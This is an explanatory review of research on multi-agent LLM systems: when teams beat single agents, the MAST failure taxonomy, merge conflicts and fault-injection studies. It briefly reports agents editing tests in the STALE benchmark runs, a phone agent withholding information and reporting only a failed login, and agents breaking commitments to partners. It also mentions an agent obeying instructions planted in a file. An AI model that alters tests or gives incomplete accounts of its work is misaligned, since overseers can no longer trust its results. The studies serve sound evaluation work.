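Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a product that answers questions by searching the web and other sources. A lead agent plans the search, starts three to five subagents at once, and combines what they find. On Anthropic's internal test, Claude Opus 4 leading a group of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team got it right by dividing the task into parts, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

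The reasoning is that a search involves reading far more text than is kept, and agents with separate contexts can together read much more than the 200,000 tokens that one Claude context then held. Cognition's objection matters little here because one company's board doesn't depend on another's. Parallel work also cut the time for complex queries by up to 90%. In *Anthropic*, a note on the post, Willison (2025) wrote that the post had ended his scepticism about multi-agent systems.

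But teams also use more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, the number of tokens explained about 80% of the performance differences in Anthropic's tests. Much of the 90.2% gain may therefore come from reading more rather than from using several agents. It is partly true that a single agent has no room in its context for all those tokens, but the Kimi results suggest that one with good context management can close most of such a gap.

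The two companies disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic conceded in the same post that most coding work has fewer parts that can run in parallel than research does, and LangChain points out that reading is easier to split across agents than writing. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026) reports Anthropic's later, more cautious advice that most development teams don't need several agents, which typically use three to ten times as many tokens as one. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends long-running agent teams for independent jobs, such as moving each service in a large codebase to a new framework, and its warning about shared code is much the same as Yan's objection.

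### A test with equal budgets

Neither company published a comparison with the budget held fixed. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, set out to provide one. The work comes mainly from Google and MIT, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*. It compares five arrangements:

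- Single agent: one model in a loop with tools.
- Independent: several agents work without contact, and a last step joins their outputs without voting or comparing them.
- Centralised: an orchestrator assigns work and reviews the results over several rounds.
- Decentralised: every agent debates with every other until they agree.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator directs the workers, who can also send each other some messages.

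The researchers ran these with nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all well behind the models of late 2026. The researchers tested all nine models on four benchmarks, but only eight on the two coding benchmarks, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7 by then. With five arrangements, that makes (4 × 9 + 2 × 8) × 5 = 260 configurations. Every arrangement had the same tools, task prompts and maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than the agent working alone.

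In this table, the last two columns show the change relative to the single agent's score.

| Benchmark | Single agent solved | Independent | Centralised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent (analyst questions) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| PlanCraft (crafting in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
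| SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported bugs) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Decentralised teams did best on BrowseComp-Plus (+9% compared with a single agent) and WorkBench (+6%). Every team design did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft and SWE-bench Verified, where hybrid teams had the smallest losses (−39% and −2%). The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, but this average is not very informative because the results ranged from −70% to +81%.

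The transcripts help to explain the two extremes. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the material and crafts the item, in three turns. A centralised team gave one agent the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. The lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent did anything necessary. In Finance Agent, one worker could read news and regulation while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. These are separate bodies of text, so the orchestrator only had to combine the findings.

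### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

Kim and colleagues define several measures of what coordination costs. With T for the number of turns and S for the share of tasks solved, three of them are:

Overhead = (T_team − T_single) / T_single × 100%

Efficiency = S_team / (T_team / T_single)

Task-level error amplification = (1 − S_team) / (1 − S_single)

A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, 3.85 times the single agent's 7.2, which is an overhead of 285%. The team solved 46.3% of tasks, so its efficiency (success rate divided by the ratio of turns) was 0.463 / 3.85 = 0.12.

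| | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The last row contains the study's best-known numbers. The December 2025 abstract reported that independent agents "amplify errors 17.2×" and that central coordination limits this to 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of wrong answers, though they are easy to read that way. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have only 1.87 times as many failures.

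The current text separates the two meanings. The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 now refer to a trace-level measure, which uses token records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The text gives about 1.1 to 1.3 for the task-level measure, which matches the ordinary sense of error amplification. The average success rates in the table give task-level values of 1.18 for independent agents and 1.01 for a centralised team, so independent agents did worse, but by far less than a factor of 17.

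Even as a measure of extra work, the 17.2 is puzzling. Independent agents exchange no messages, and the same study records no coordination failures for them, yet they score by far the highest on a measure of coordination failure. That measure also didn't help predict success once the other measures were in the model (p = 0.66). For these reasons, it would be unwise to base a safety argument on this number.

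The token budgets may not have been equal either. The study reports matching every arrangement at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt. But it also reports 67.7 successes per unit of tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team, although they solved almost the same share of tasks. Both figures can be right only if the team used about three times as many tokens. The matched budget may leave out the messages between agents. If so, the comparison favoured the teams, which makes their poor results on coding more convincing.

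Overhead grew quickly as teams got larger. A curve fitted to the averages predicts 69 turns for a team of six and 157 for a team of ten. In a separate test on team size, the weak Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier in decentralised teams and gained little beyond five agents in centralised ones. On BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams with a weak orchestrator and strong workers beat those with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, for all three companies' models. Anthropic's research system gave the lead role to its stronger model, so that choice may be worth reconsidering.

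### The 45% threshold

The study's main practical finding is that a team seldom helps once a single agent can already solve about 45% of the tasks. The number comes from a regression, an equation fitted to the 260 results. With n for the number of agents and P for the single agent's score, the two terms behind the threshold are

0.040 · log(1 + n) − 0.236 · P · log(1 + n)

which equals log(1 + n) · (0.040 − 0.236 P). The bracket reaches zero when P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. Above that, these terms lower the predicted score as the team grows. P is in standard deviations from the average here, and Kim and colleagues convert 0.17 into a raw score of roughly 45%. The intuition is simple enough: a capable single agent leaves little to gain, while the cost of coordination stays the same.

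They then tested the rule with eight models on both SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, and it was right in 15 of the 16 cases (94%). This is better evidence than the regression alone, because the 45% figure was already in the December version, which had no software engineering benchmark.

The rule is still uncertain because each case rests on only 20 tasks. One task is worth five percentage points, and the uncertainty on a typical score is about 20 points either way. The reported significance test also compares the rule with chance, which is a weak baseline. A stronger baseline would be to predict that teams never help, which would also do well on SWE-bench Verified, where all four team designs scored below the single agent on average. The rule fits Terminal-Bench less well. The average single-agent score there was 34.4%, well under the threshold, but centralised teams still did 19% worse.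 A low single-agent score means that a team might be worth trying, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular team will help.

The exact position of the threshold is also uncertain. The 0.040 in the equation has a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so it could easily be zero. The threshold would then be the average single-agent score in the data, about 46%, and a harder or easier set of benchmarks would have produced a different threshold.

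The effect is also less firmly established than the study suggests. Results on the same benchmark resemble each other, so 260 configurations are not 260 independent pieces of evidence. After correcting for this, the researchers report that capability saturation is their most robust result. But the term that survives most clearly (p = 0.004) is the single agent's score by itself, and its coefficient is positive, which means that, as expected, tasks that are easier for one agent are easier for every arrangement. The researchers describe the negative term that produces the threshold as a "directional pattern". A related term, which combines the single agent's score with trace-level error amplification, does survive (p = 0.03) and points the same way as the negative term. The journal abstract sensibly describes the threshold as "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

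### How the results changed

Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* summarises an earlier version of the study, which had only the first four benchmarks. Adding two more weakened several of the main results.

| | December 2025 | Current version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Benchmarks | 4, none on software engineering | 6, two on coding and command-line work |
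| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| Saturation coefficient | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| Meaning of 17.2 and 4.4 | Errors amplified | Extra work, estimated from traces |

R² measures how much of the variation in scores an equation accounts for. An R² of 0 means the equation predicts no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it predicts perfectly. "Cross-validated" means that the researchers tested the equation on configurations they had not used to fit it. So the current equation accounts for about 37% of the variation, or 41% with a different measure of model ability.

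Most of that score has nothing to do with coordination. An equation with four parameters, covering the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. The full equation, with 20 parameters, reaches 0.373, and its score varied by 0.170 between parts of the data. On AIC, a standard score that penalises extra parameters, the full equation is the worst of the four that Kim and colleagues compare. One likely reason is that they gave each arrangement a single value for overhead, efficiency and the other coordination measures, whatever the task. With only five arrangements, the equation can hardly separate the effect of high overhead from that of any other peculiarity of hybrid teams.

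The equation is better at ranking arrangements. It picks the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, against 20% for a random choice. But those configurations come from benchmarks partly used to fit the equation. The December version also claimed a very good fit (R² of 0.89) on whole benchmarks left out of the fitting, but the current version acknowledges that predicting scores on an unfamiliar kind of task is hard. A developer with a new kind of project should probably treat the threshold as a first guess and run a small trial.

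### Pairs of agents that can talk

Yan's argument is about agents that write code at the same time, which is almost exactly what the Stanford benchmark *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests. It has more than 600 tasks based on 12 real open-source libraries in four programming languages. In each task, two agents build one feature each and can message each other as they work. The features are compatible but touch related code, so the agents' changes can conflict. The researchers then merge the two sets of changes and run tests for both features. For comparison, one agent builds both features alone.

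With GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on about 25% of tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both jobs. Across the models tested, working together lowered success by 30% on average. Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents also broke commitments or misjudged what their partners would do. This supports Yan's conclusion but complicates his explanation, because missing context can't be the whole problem if agents that have a way to share it still fail.

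Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, found something similar when they had 32 models solve mazes alone and in pairs. In the pairs, each agent had a map with some parts hidden, so the two had to share information and agree on a route. Many models that did well alone did much worse with a partner, even a copy of themselves. Some small models that were good at mazes failed almost completely in certain pairs. Results often improved when the stronger model began the conversation, and having it handle the opening before a weaker model took over closed much of the gap. Solving a maze is very different from building software, but it isolates the skill of working with a partner from the skill of programming.

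Both studies used models that are now about a year old or older, so neither result measures the products of late 2026. Newer models may collaborate much better, particularly if companies have trained them to.

### Small tests and large projects

A team of 64 agents could translate Bun in 11 days, even though two agents struggle to add two features to a library, because the jobs differ in several ways.

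One difference is size. A budget of 4,800 reasoning tokens corresponds to about 3,600 words of English, so the single agent in that study probably never ran short of context. The study therefore probably did not test Anthropic's main reason for using a team, which is that one agent can run out of context. If each line is about ten tokens, which is a guess, Bun's 535,496 lines come to over five million tokens, or about 27 context windows of 200,000 tokens. A single agent could not have held all of this at once and would have had to work from summaries and partial views, so it would have largely lost the advantage of having seen everything.

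Time also matters more on a large project. In the equal-budget study, three decentralised agents took 26.1 turns between them. Even if they had split these evenly and worked simultaneously, each would have taken 8.7 turns, more than the 7.2 that one agent needed alone. The team cost more and wouldn't have finished sooner. For Bun, 64 agents over 11 days comes to at most 704 agent-days, so one agent might have needed nearly two years. A company may be willing to pay for several times as many tokens to avoid that wait. None of the benchmarks above gives credit for finishing early.

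The large projects also had ways to settle decisions in advance. Sumner's translation rules and Bun's original code provided much of the coordination that agents failed to achieve through conversation in *CooperBench*. Cognition's objection applies fully to a project with neither such rules nor existing code, like the to-do list.

The 45% rule is of little use for projects like these because it needs a success rate over many similar tasks, and the Bun port is a single project. A direct test would be to give a single agent the same port, with good context management and the same budget, and see how far it gets. Nobody has published such a test, which is understandable given the cost and a wait of possibly two years.

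## How teams of agents fail

Success rates show how often a team does worse than a single agent, but finding out what went wrong in a failed run requires reading its traces. The best-known attempt to do this is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri, Pan and colleagues, mostly at Berkeley. They sorted the failures they found into 14 modes, which make up the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST).

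### How the Berkeley group built its list

Six people with experience of agent systems read more than 150 traces from five frameworks, without starting from a list of expected errors. They noted what went wrong and grouped their notes until new traces added nothing. The frameworks were MetaGPT, ChatDev, AG2, HyperAgent, in which a planner directs agents that search, edit and run code, and AppWorld, in which a supervisor directs agents for services such as Gmail and Spotify. The traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, and the paper reports that each person spent over 20 hours reading. Even if they divided the traces among themselves, at 20 hours each they would have had to read about five lines a second, so they probably skimmed much of the text.

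Three annotators then labelled the same traces separately to see whether they agreed. They measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels and p_e is the share that chance would produce. If two people agreed on 95% of labels and chance would produce 60% agreement, kappa would be 0.35 / 0.40, or about 0.88.

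On the first five traces, agreement between the annotators (kappa) was only 0.24. They rewrote the definitions and tried again on two new sets of five traces, scoring 0.92 and 0.84. The average of those two scores is 0.88, the paper's headline figure, so that figure seems to rest on ten traces. It is good evidence that three people who have spent hours arguing over the definitions can apply them consistently, but weaker evidence that a newcomer could. Agreement was 0.79 on traces from two more frameworks, Magentic-One and OpenManus, which the group had set aside for this test.

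The NeurIPS conference version of *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* describes a dataset that has since grown to more than 1,600 traces from the seven frameworks. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, counted 1,642 in the public release in August 2026. People read only about 150 closely, so most of the labels must come from a language model. Cemri and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the failure definitions with some examples and compared its labels with their own. The two sets of labels matched 94% of the time, but most failure modes are absent from any one trace, so "no" is usually the right answer. The model found 77% of the failures people had marked, and people had not marked about one in six of the failures it reported.

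### The 14 modes

These shares come from the paper's April 2025 version, which covers just over 200 traces. Each is a share of all the failures found, and one run can have several.

| Category | Mode | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification (41.8%) | Repeating a step | 17.1% |
| | Disobeying the task description | 11.0% |
| | Not recognising when to stop | 9.8% |
| | Losing the conversation history | 3.3% |
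| | Disobeying the assigned role | 0.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (36.9%) | Reasoning one way and acting another | 14.0% |
| | Not asking for clarification | 11.7% |
| | Drifting off the task | 7.2% |
| | Restarting the conversation | 2.3% |
| | Withholding information | 1.7% |
| | Ignoring another agent's input | 0.2% |
| Verification (21.3%) | Ending too early | 7.8% |
| | Checking too little or not at all | 6.8% |
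| | Checking wrongly | 6.7% |

Specification failures are those the researchers trace to the system's design or prompts. For example, they blame repeated steps on rigid turn-taking. They also describe ChatDev disobeying a task description. Asked for Wordle, a game in which players guess a new five-letter word each day, it wrote a program that used a small fixed list of words. When the researchers specified that there should be no fixed list, ChatDev still used one and introduced new errors.

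Misalignment covers breakdowns while agents work together. In the to-do project, an engineer agent's actions don't match its reasoning if it notes the need to handle tasks with no date but then submits code that crashes on them. A worker that guesses whether "due today" includes overdue tasks has failed to ask for clarification. The paper's clearest example is of a rarer mode, withholding information. A supervisor told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent had read documentation that gave the phone number as the username, but it tried the email address anyway and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor didn't ask why, and the logins kept failing.

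The verification category covers work that ends too soon or is poorly checked. A chess program from ChatDev passed every review and still accepted illegal moves, because the reviewers checked things like whether the code compiled and had comments. The 21.3% figure for this category understates how often checking fails, because when an early mistake gets past a reviewer, MAST classifies it by where it began, not as a verification failure.

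Repeating steps, not recognising when to stop and ending too early fall under different categories, but together they make up about 35% of the failures. Knowing when to move on therefore seems to be as large a problem as any of the categories. The stopping rules that search a message for "TERMINATE" are part of this problem.

MAST covers only failures to do the task correctly. It leaves out inefficiency, as in an AppWorld run where two agents took ten rounds to fetch ten songs one at a time, although a single request could have returned them all. It also leaves out security, so it has no failure mode for an agent that obeys an instruction planted in a file.

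### Failure rates and repairs

The failure rates in Cemri and colleagues' paper changed between its first version and its second, five weeks later. They ran the frameworks on GPT-4o and Claude 3 models, which are now well out of date. ProgramDev is a set of small programming tasks, such as Tic-Tac-Toe, chess and Sudoku.

| Framework | Tasks | Failed, March 2025 | Failed, April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
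| MetaGPT | ProgramDev | 34.0% | 60.0% |
| ChatDev | ProgramDev | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| HyperAgent | SWE-bench Lite (reported bugs) | 74.7% | 74.7% |
| AppWorld | Test-C (everyday apps) | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| AG2 | GSM-Plus, later OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 15.2% | 41.0% |
| Magentic-One | GAIA (research questions) | not included | 62.0% |

Harder problems may explain the change for AG2, but MetaGPT's failure rate nearly doubled on a benchmark with the same name. MetaGPT did better than ChatDev both times, though its lead shrank from 41 points to 7, or about two programs in a set of 30. The categories' shares of failures also changed, with verification falling from 31.4% in March to 21.3% in April. The list of failure modes is therefore more reliable than any ranking of them.

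Cemri and colleagues tried two repairs on ChatDev to see whether the failures were easy to prevent, keeping the model and the users' requests the same. Clearer role descriptions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points. Changing the team's structure to add a check of the finished program against the user's overall goal raised it by 15.6 points. If the starting rate was the 25% reported in the March version of the paper, which the April version still cites in one place, the second repair raised it to about 41%, so most programs still failed. The test set seems to have had only about 30 tasks, so the gains amount to roughly three and five more working programs.

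### Does "misalignment between agents" mean what it suggests?

Ishfaq and Melo reread many of the traces labeled as misalignment, looking for cases in which one agent had misjudged what another knew or intended. Of the 423 traces they started with, 258 came from AG2 runs that paired a mathematics solver with a proxy that only executes code. The proxy has no knowledge or intentions for the solver to misjudge, so any failures in those runs were problems of tool use or message format.

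They then examined 242 traces from other frameworks, 217 of them from MetaGPT, and found 39 clear cases. In one, a coder agent wrote a time as "HH:MM" where the scheduling code needed a whole number, and the tester didn't check the format before testing. The count of 39 is probably too low, because the trace also had to show what the better action would have been. All 13 ChatDev traces were ambiguous, often because a setting that favours graphical interfaces was another possible cause.

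This doesn't refute MAST, because its definition of misalignment covers more than misjudging another agent. But the 36.9% does not measure the share of failures that better communication would prevent.

### Later studies of failed runs

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* studies agents that debate a question over several rounds. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 tasks on open-weight models, some very small, and analyzed 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer. They found that the agents failed to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates, and that 83.4% had a problem in how the group reached its decision. The first figure is not very surprising, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover.

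Their comparison with 500 successful debates is more informative. It leaves out the coding tasks.

| Error present in the debate | Successful | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the problem | 8% | 60% |

Successful groups made reasoning errors just as often as failed ones but were much less likely to settle on them. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Giving agents a way to look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining facts. For agents working on software, running the program probably serves the same purpose.

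Two other papers apply similar labels to agent runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found that repeated steps were still the most common MAST failure with Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-OSS-120B, all newer than the models in the original study. Incorrect checking best distinguished failed runs from successful ones, appearing in 66% of Gemini's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that models differ in how they typically fail, and that several models acting as judges disagreed about why the same run had failed. This disagreement is a reason to treat any table of model-assigned labels, including MAST's, as approximate.

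### What developers report

*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines failures from the developers' perspective. It draws on 22,848 closed issues (problem reports and requests) from 21 projects, including AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev. A model and then a person narrowed these to 944 that concerned multi-agent work.

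The largest group, 22.0%, concerned orchestration and execution. The most common complaints in this group were about handing work from one agent to another and about agents running in the wrong order. One AutoGen user wrote that "termination on the receiving agent doesn't terminate the program". Memory and shared state came second at 14.7%, mostly because context disappeared between agents or agents held different versions of it. Problems with the model itself made up only 1.6%.

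That last figure may understate how often models are at fault, because people report problems to a framework's developers when they think the framework can fix them, and a user whose agent reasons badly may change the prompt or the model instead. Security made up 0.3%, about three issues, but this reflects what people report in public more than how secure the systems are. *A Large-Scale Study on the Development and Issues of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), which wasn't limited to multi-agent problems, classed 10% of labelled issues as agent issues and 14% as infrastructure issues, such as builds and dependencies, so much of the trouble with these frameworks is ordinary software trouble.

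The newer studies broadly support MAST's account of where things go wrong. Lost context, bad handoffs, runs that don't stop properly and weak checks appear in both the traces and the complaints. The newer studies can't confirm MAST's percentages, because each study sorts different material into different categories. None of these studies covers the large lead-and-worker coding runs of 2026, in which many agents change one program at once.

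### Changes that merge cleanly and still conflict

When agents work in parallel, their changes can conflict even if neither agent's own trace shows a problem. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (2026) distinguishes three layers of conflict between two sets of changes. In a textual conflict, git can't combine the edits. In a build conflict, the edits combine, but the result fails to compile or fails automatic code checks. In a semantic conflict, the program builds, but one change relies on an assumption that the other breaks.

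Textual conflicts are the easiest to count, so large surveys focus on them. *AgenticFlict* (2026), for instance, found that coding agents differ in how often their proposed changes conflict with other code and in how many lines are affected. Even when textual conflicts are rare, changes that merge cleanly can still be incompatible in what the code does.

To see how this happens with the to-do list, suppose workers A and B now both treat dates as text, which removes their earlier mismatch. B has also received the rule about overdue tasks, so its filter returns everything due on or before a given day.

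```
Worker A, store.py     saves and loads due dates as day-month-year
A's test               save "05-12-2026", load "05-12-2026"    passes

Worker B, filter.py    [t for t in tasks if t.due <= day]
B's test               "2026-01-06" <= "2026-12-05"            passes

Merged program on 6 January 2026, so day = "06-01-2026"
"05-12-2026" <= "06-01-2026"    True     due in December, listed now
"31-12-2025" <= "06-01-2026"    False    six days overdue, missing
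```

Python compares text from left to right, so it compares the day in A's dates first. B's filter works on the year-month-day text in its own test but fails on A's dates. Nothing crashes, because both values are text, and git again reports no conflict. Both workers' tests still pass on the merged program.

The tester could easily miss the fault too. If the sample tasks are due on 4, 5 and 6 December 2026, text order and date order agree, so the list looks right. The user might discover the fault only when the month changes. Storing dates as year-month-day would have prevented it, and either worker could have done that if it had been given information about the other's work.

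### Passing alone and failing together

Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, built a benchmark called STALE for failures of this kind. They run the same tests on patch A alone, on patch B alone and on the two combined, where a patch is a set of code changes. If F_A, F_B and F_AB are the sets of tests that fail in each case, the score is

Δ = | F_AB \ (F_A ∪ F_B) |

This is the number of tests that fail only when the patches are combined. Reusing the same patches throughout rules out an agent having written worse code the second time.

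The realistic tasks came from 685 changes that people had already merged into Django, a large Python library for websites. These changes gave 4,262 pairs that touched a common file, of which 417 could be tested fairly from a shared starting point. A GPT-5-class model did both tasks in each pair separately, once in each of two agent programs, for a total of 834 runs. Grading problems caused most of the interference in the first results, which showed a good deal of it. Some agents had edited the tests, and each patch alone had been tested only on its own task, while the merged code was tested on both. After these problems were corrected, one of the 834 runs showed interference.

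One in 834 is weak evidence that such conflicts are rare. Xia and colleagues suggest that human review had already made the old changes compatible. Their filter also removed pairs whose text conflicted, about 36% of the pairs in one sample. The formula may also miss some conflicts. Taken literally, it discards tests for B's new feature, because they fail when only A's patch is present, and leaves only tests of what the program could already do. It would give the to-do list a score of zero, because a test that saves a task and then filters it can't pass with either worker's patch alone.

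The researchers also constructed conflicts. For each of 12 helper functions from Django, they wrote a patch that renamed the function, added a required input or changed the type of its result. Meanwhile, GPT-5.5 wrote code that used the old version. The merged code failed in 105 of 108 runs (97%). The design nearly guarantees that rate, because code that calls a function by its old name will fail once the function is renamed.

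Giving the agent a short message describing the other change rescued 89 of the 108 runs (82%). But the message was complete, accurate and about finished work. Real agents would have to describe changes they were still making, and Khatua and colleagues found that pairs of agents often do this badly.

Agents that work in sequence don't need to send each other messages. In *Claim Plane*, Nikolaev (2026) had the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, build 30 pairs of features from *CooperBench* either in parallel or one after the other, three times each.

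| Pairs in which both features worked | In parallel | In sequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked as conflicting (45 runs) | 6.7% | 60.0% |
| Marked as clean (45 runs) | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| All (90 runs) | 23.3% | 50.0% |

Whether agents worked in parallel or in sequence mattered only where the features conflicted. Many of the parallel runs on those features failed to merge, but even of the 15 that merged, only 3 produced two working features, compared with 27 of 43 sequential runs. The 30 pairs come from seven tasks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Nikolaev estimates that working in sequence took about 35% longer.

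Nikolaev also tested a compromise in which agents declare what they will change and a program allows parallel work only where the declarations don't overlap. The cautious version matched sequential work's 50.0%, but only by putting 87 of 90 runs in sequence. A more permissive version kept most of the clean pairs parallel, but halted 46 of 90 runs because an agent tried to edit something it hadn't declared. In 45 of those 46 runs, the agent had declared the right file but the wrong part of it. Agents don't know exactly what they will need to change until they start. A check for overlapping edits also wouldn't catch the date fault, because A and B edit different files.

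### Would better models be enough?

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't fix these failures. They compare agent teams with human organisations, in which capable people can still fail disastrously if the structure is bad. Their evidence is that changing ChatDev's prompts and structure helped while the model stayed the same. This shows that design matters, but a better model might have helped just as much. Classifying some failures as "specification" problems also presumes that design caused them. When an agent repeats a step, or ignores a plain instruction not to use a fixed word list, the cause could just as well be the limits of GPT-4o.

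There is some evidence that better models help. Earlier Claude models failed to build Carlini's compiler, but a newer one succeeded. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, GPT-OSS-120B repeated steps 86 times and Gemini 3 Flash 36 times, so the choice of model seems to affect even this, the most common failure. A single agent can also repeat steps, disobey the task and check work badly, and there is little reason to expect these weaknesses to persist however much models improve.

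The conjecture is more convincing for failures caused by missing information. GPT-5.5 is far stronger than GPT-4o, but it still failed in nearly all the constructed Django runs until it received a short message describing what had changed. Nikolaev's model also did far better on conflicting pairs when the second agent could build on the first one's work. In *CooperBench*, the leading models' scores fell more than those of the weaker Qwen models when they worked in pairs. The Qwen models scored poorly alone, so their scores had less room to fall, but the leading models' programming skill clearly had not made them good at coordinating.

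Some failures happen outside the model. Rehman and colleagues quote an issue in which a framework dropped some agents' results when it combined parallel work, so no model could have used them.

A stronger worker B might still avoid the date fault. It could ask which format A uses, look at A's working copy if it has access, or reject any date not in year-month-day form. A stronger lead might specify the format in both briefs. Each of these requires a model that anticipates the problem and a system that lets it act, so better models and better organisation are partly complements. To separate their effects, researchers could run ChatDev and MetaGPT on ProgramDev with GPT-4o and with a current model, first unchanged and then with the repaired prompts and structure. People would then label the failures without knowing which run they came from.

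## How errors spread and how well reviewing agents catch them

Suppose the to-do project passes through five stages, like MetaGPT's requirements, design, task list, code and tests, and each stage is right 95% of the time. All five are right in 0.95⁵ of runs, or 77%. If a reviewer after each stage catches 80% of the errors and the stage fixes them, the error rate per stage falls from 5% to 1%, and all five stages are right in 95% of runs.

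The reviewer may run on the same model as the author, though, and miss half of the errors every time because it has the same blind spots. If it catches 80% of the other half, it catches 40% overall. Each stage keeps an error rate of 3%, and only 86% of runs come out right. For n stages with error rate e, where a share v of errors is visible to the reviewer and it catches a share c of those,

success = (1 − e(1 − vc))ⁿ

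This assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that any surviving error ruins the program, that the stage fixes every error the reviewer catches, and that the reviewer never spoils correct work. None of these is quite true. If every stage fails on the same difficult 5% of requests, 95% of runs succeed without any reviewer. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors also has no net benefit if it causes the author to break 4.2% of correct work, because 0.95 × 0.042 is about the same as 0.05 × 0.80. For the reviewer with blind spots, the break-even point is 2.1%.

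### Breaking a team on purpose

To see how errors spread, researchers often use fault injection: they put a known fault into a working system and check whether the final result is still correct. In *MAS-FIRE*, Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026) defined 15 types of fault and injected them by changing agents' prompts, rewriting agents' outputs before the next agent read them, and duplicating or misdirecting messages. They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with the weaker DeepSeek-V3. MetaGPT solved short Python problems, CAMEL did online shopping tasks, and Table-Critic answered questions about tables, using a judge that checks each answer and sends faulty ones back for repair.

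The robustness score is the share of tasks the system still solves with the fault, out of those it solves without the fault. The ranges below cover the two models.

| Injected fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A plan that no agent can carry out | 44–56% | Over 89% |
| Two conflicting roles in one prompt | 24–32% | 79–91% |
| A contradictory or vague user request | At most 14% | 17–41% |
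| An order to trust another agent's output | 0% | 6–71% |

When the plan is bad, Table-Critic has an advantage of about 45 percentage points over MetaGPT, which Jia and colleagues attribute to Table-Critic's repair loop. When information goes missing, MetaGPT has an advantage of about 25 points over CAMEL, which they attribute to MetaGPT's shared message pool, where a later agent can look up the information. Both explanations are plausible, but each system was tested on its own benchmark, so the gaps also reflect differences between the tasks, which were writing a function, buying a product and reading a table. Running MetaGPT with and without its pool would be a cleaner test of the pool's effect.

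The low scores for vague requests were probably unavoidable. When one such fault changes "Sort by revenue descending" to "Organize the data appropriately", no reviewer inside the team can recover the original wording. Nor can a reviewer recover the user's unstated wish to see overdue tasks.

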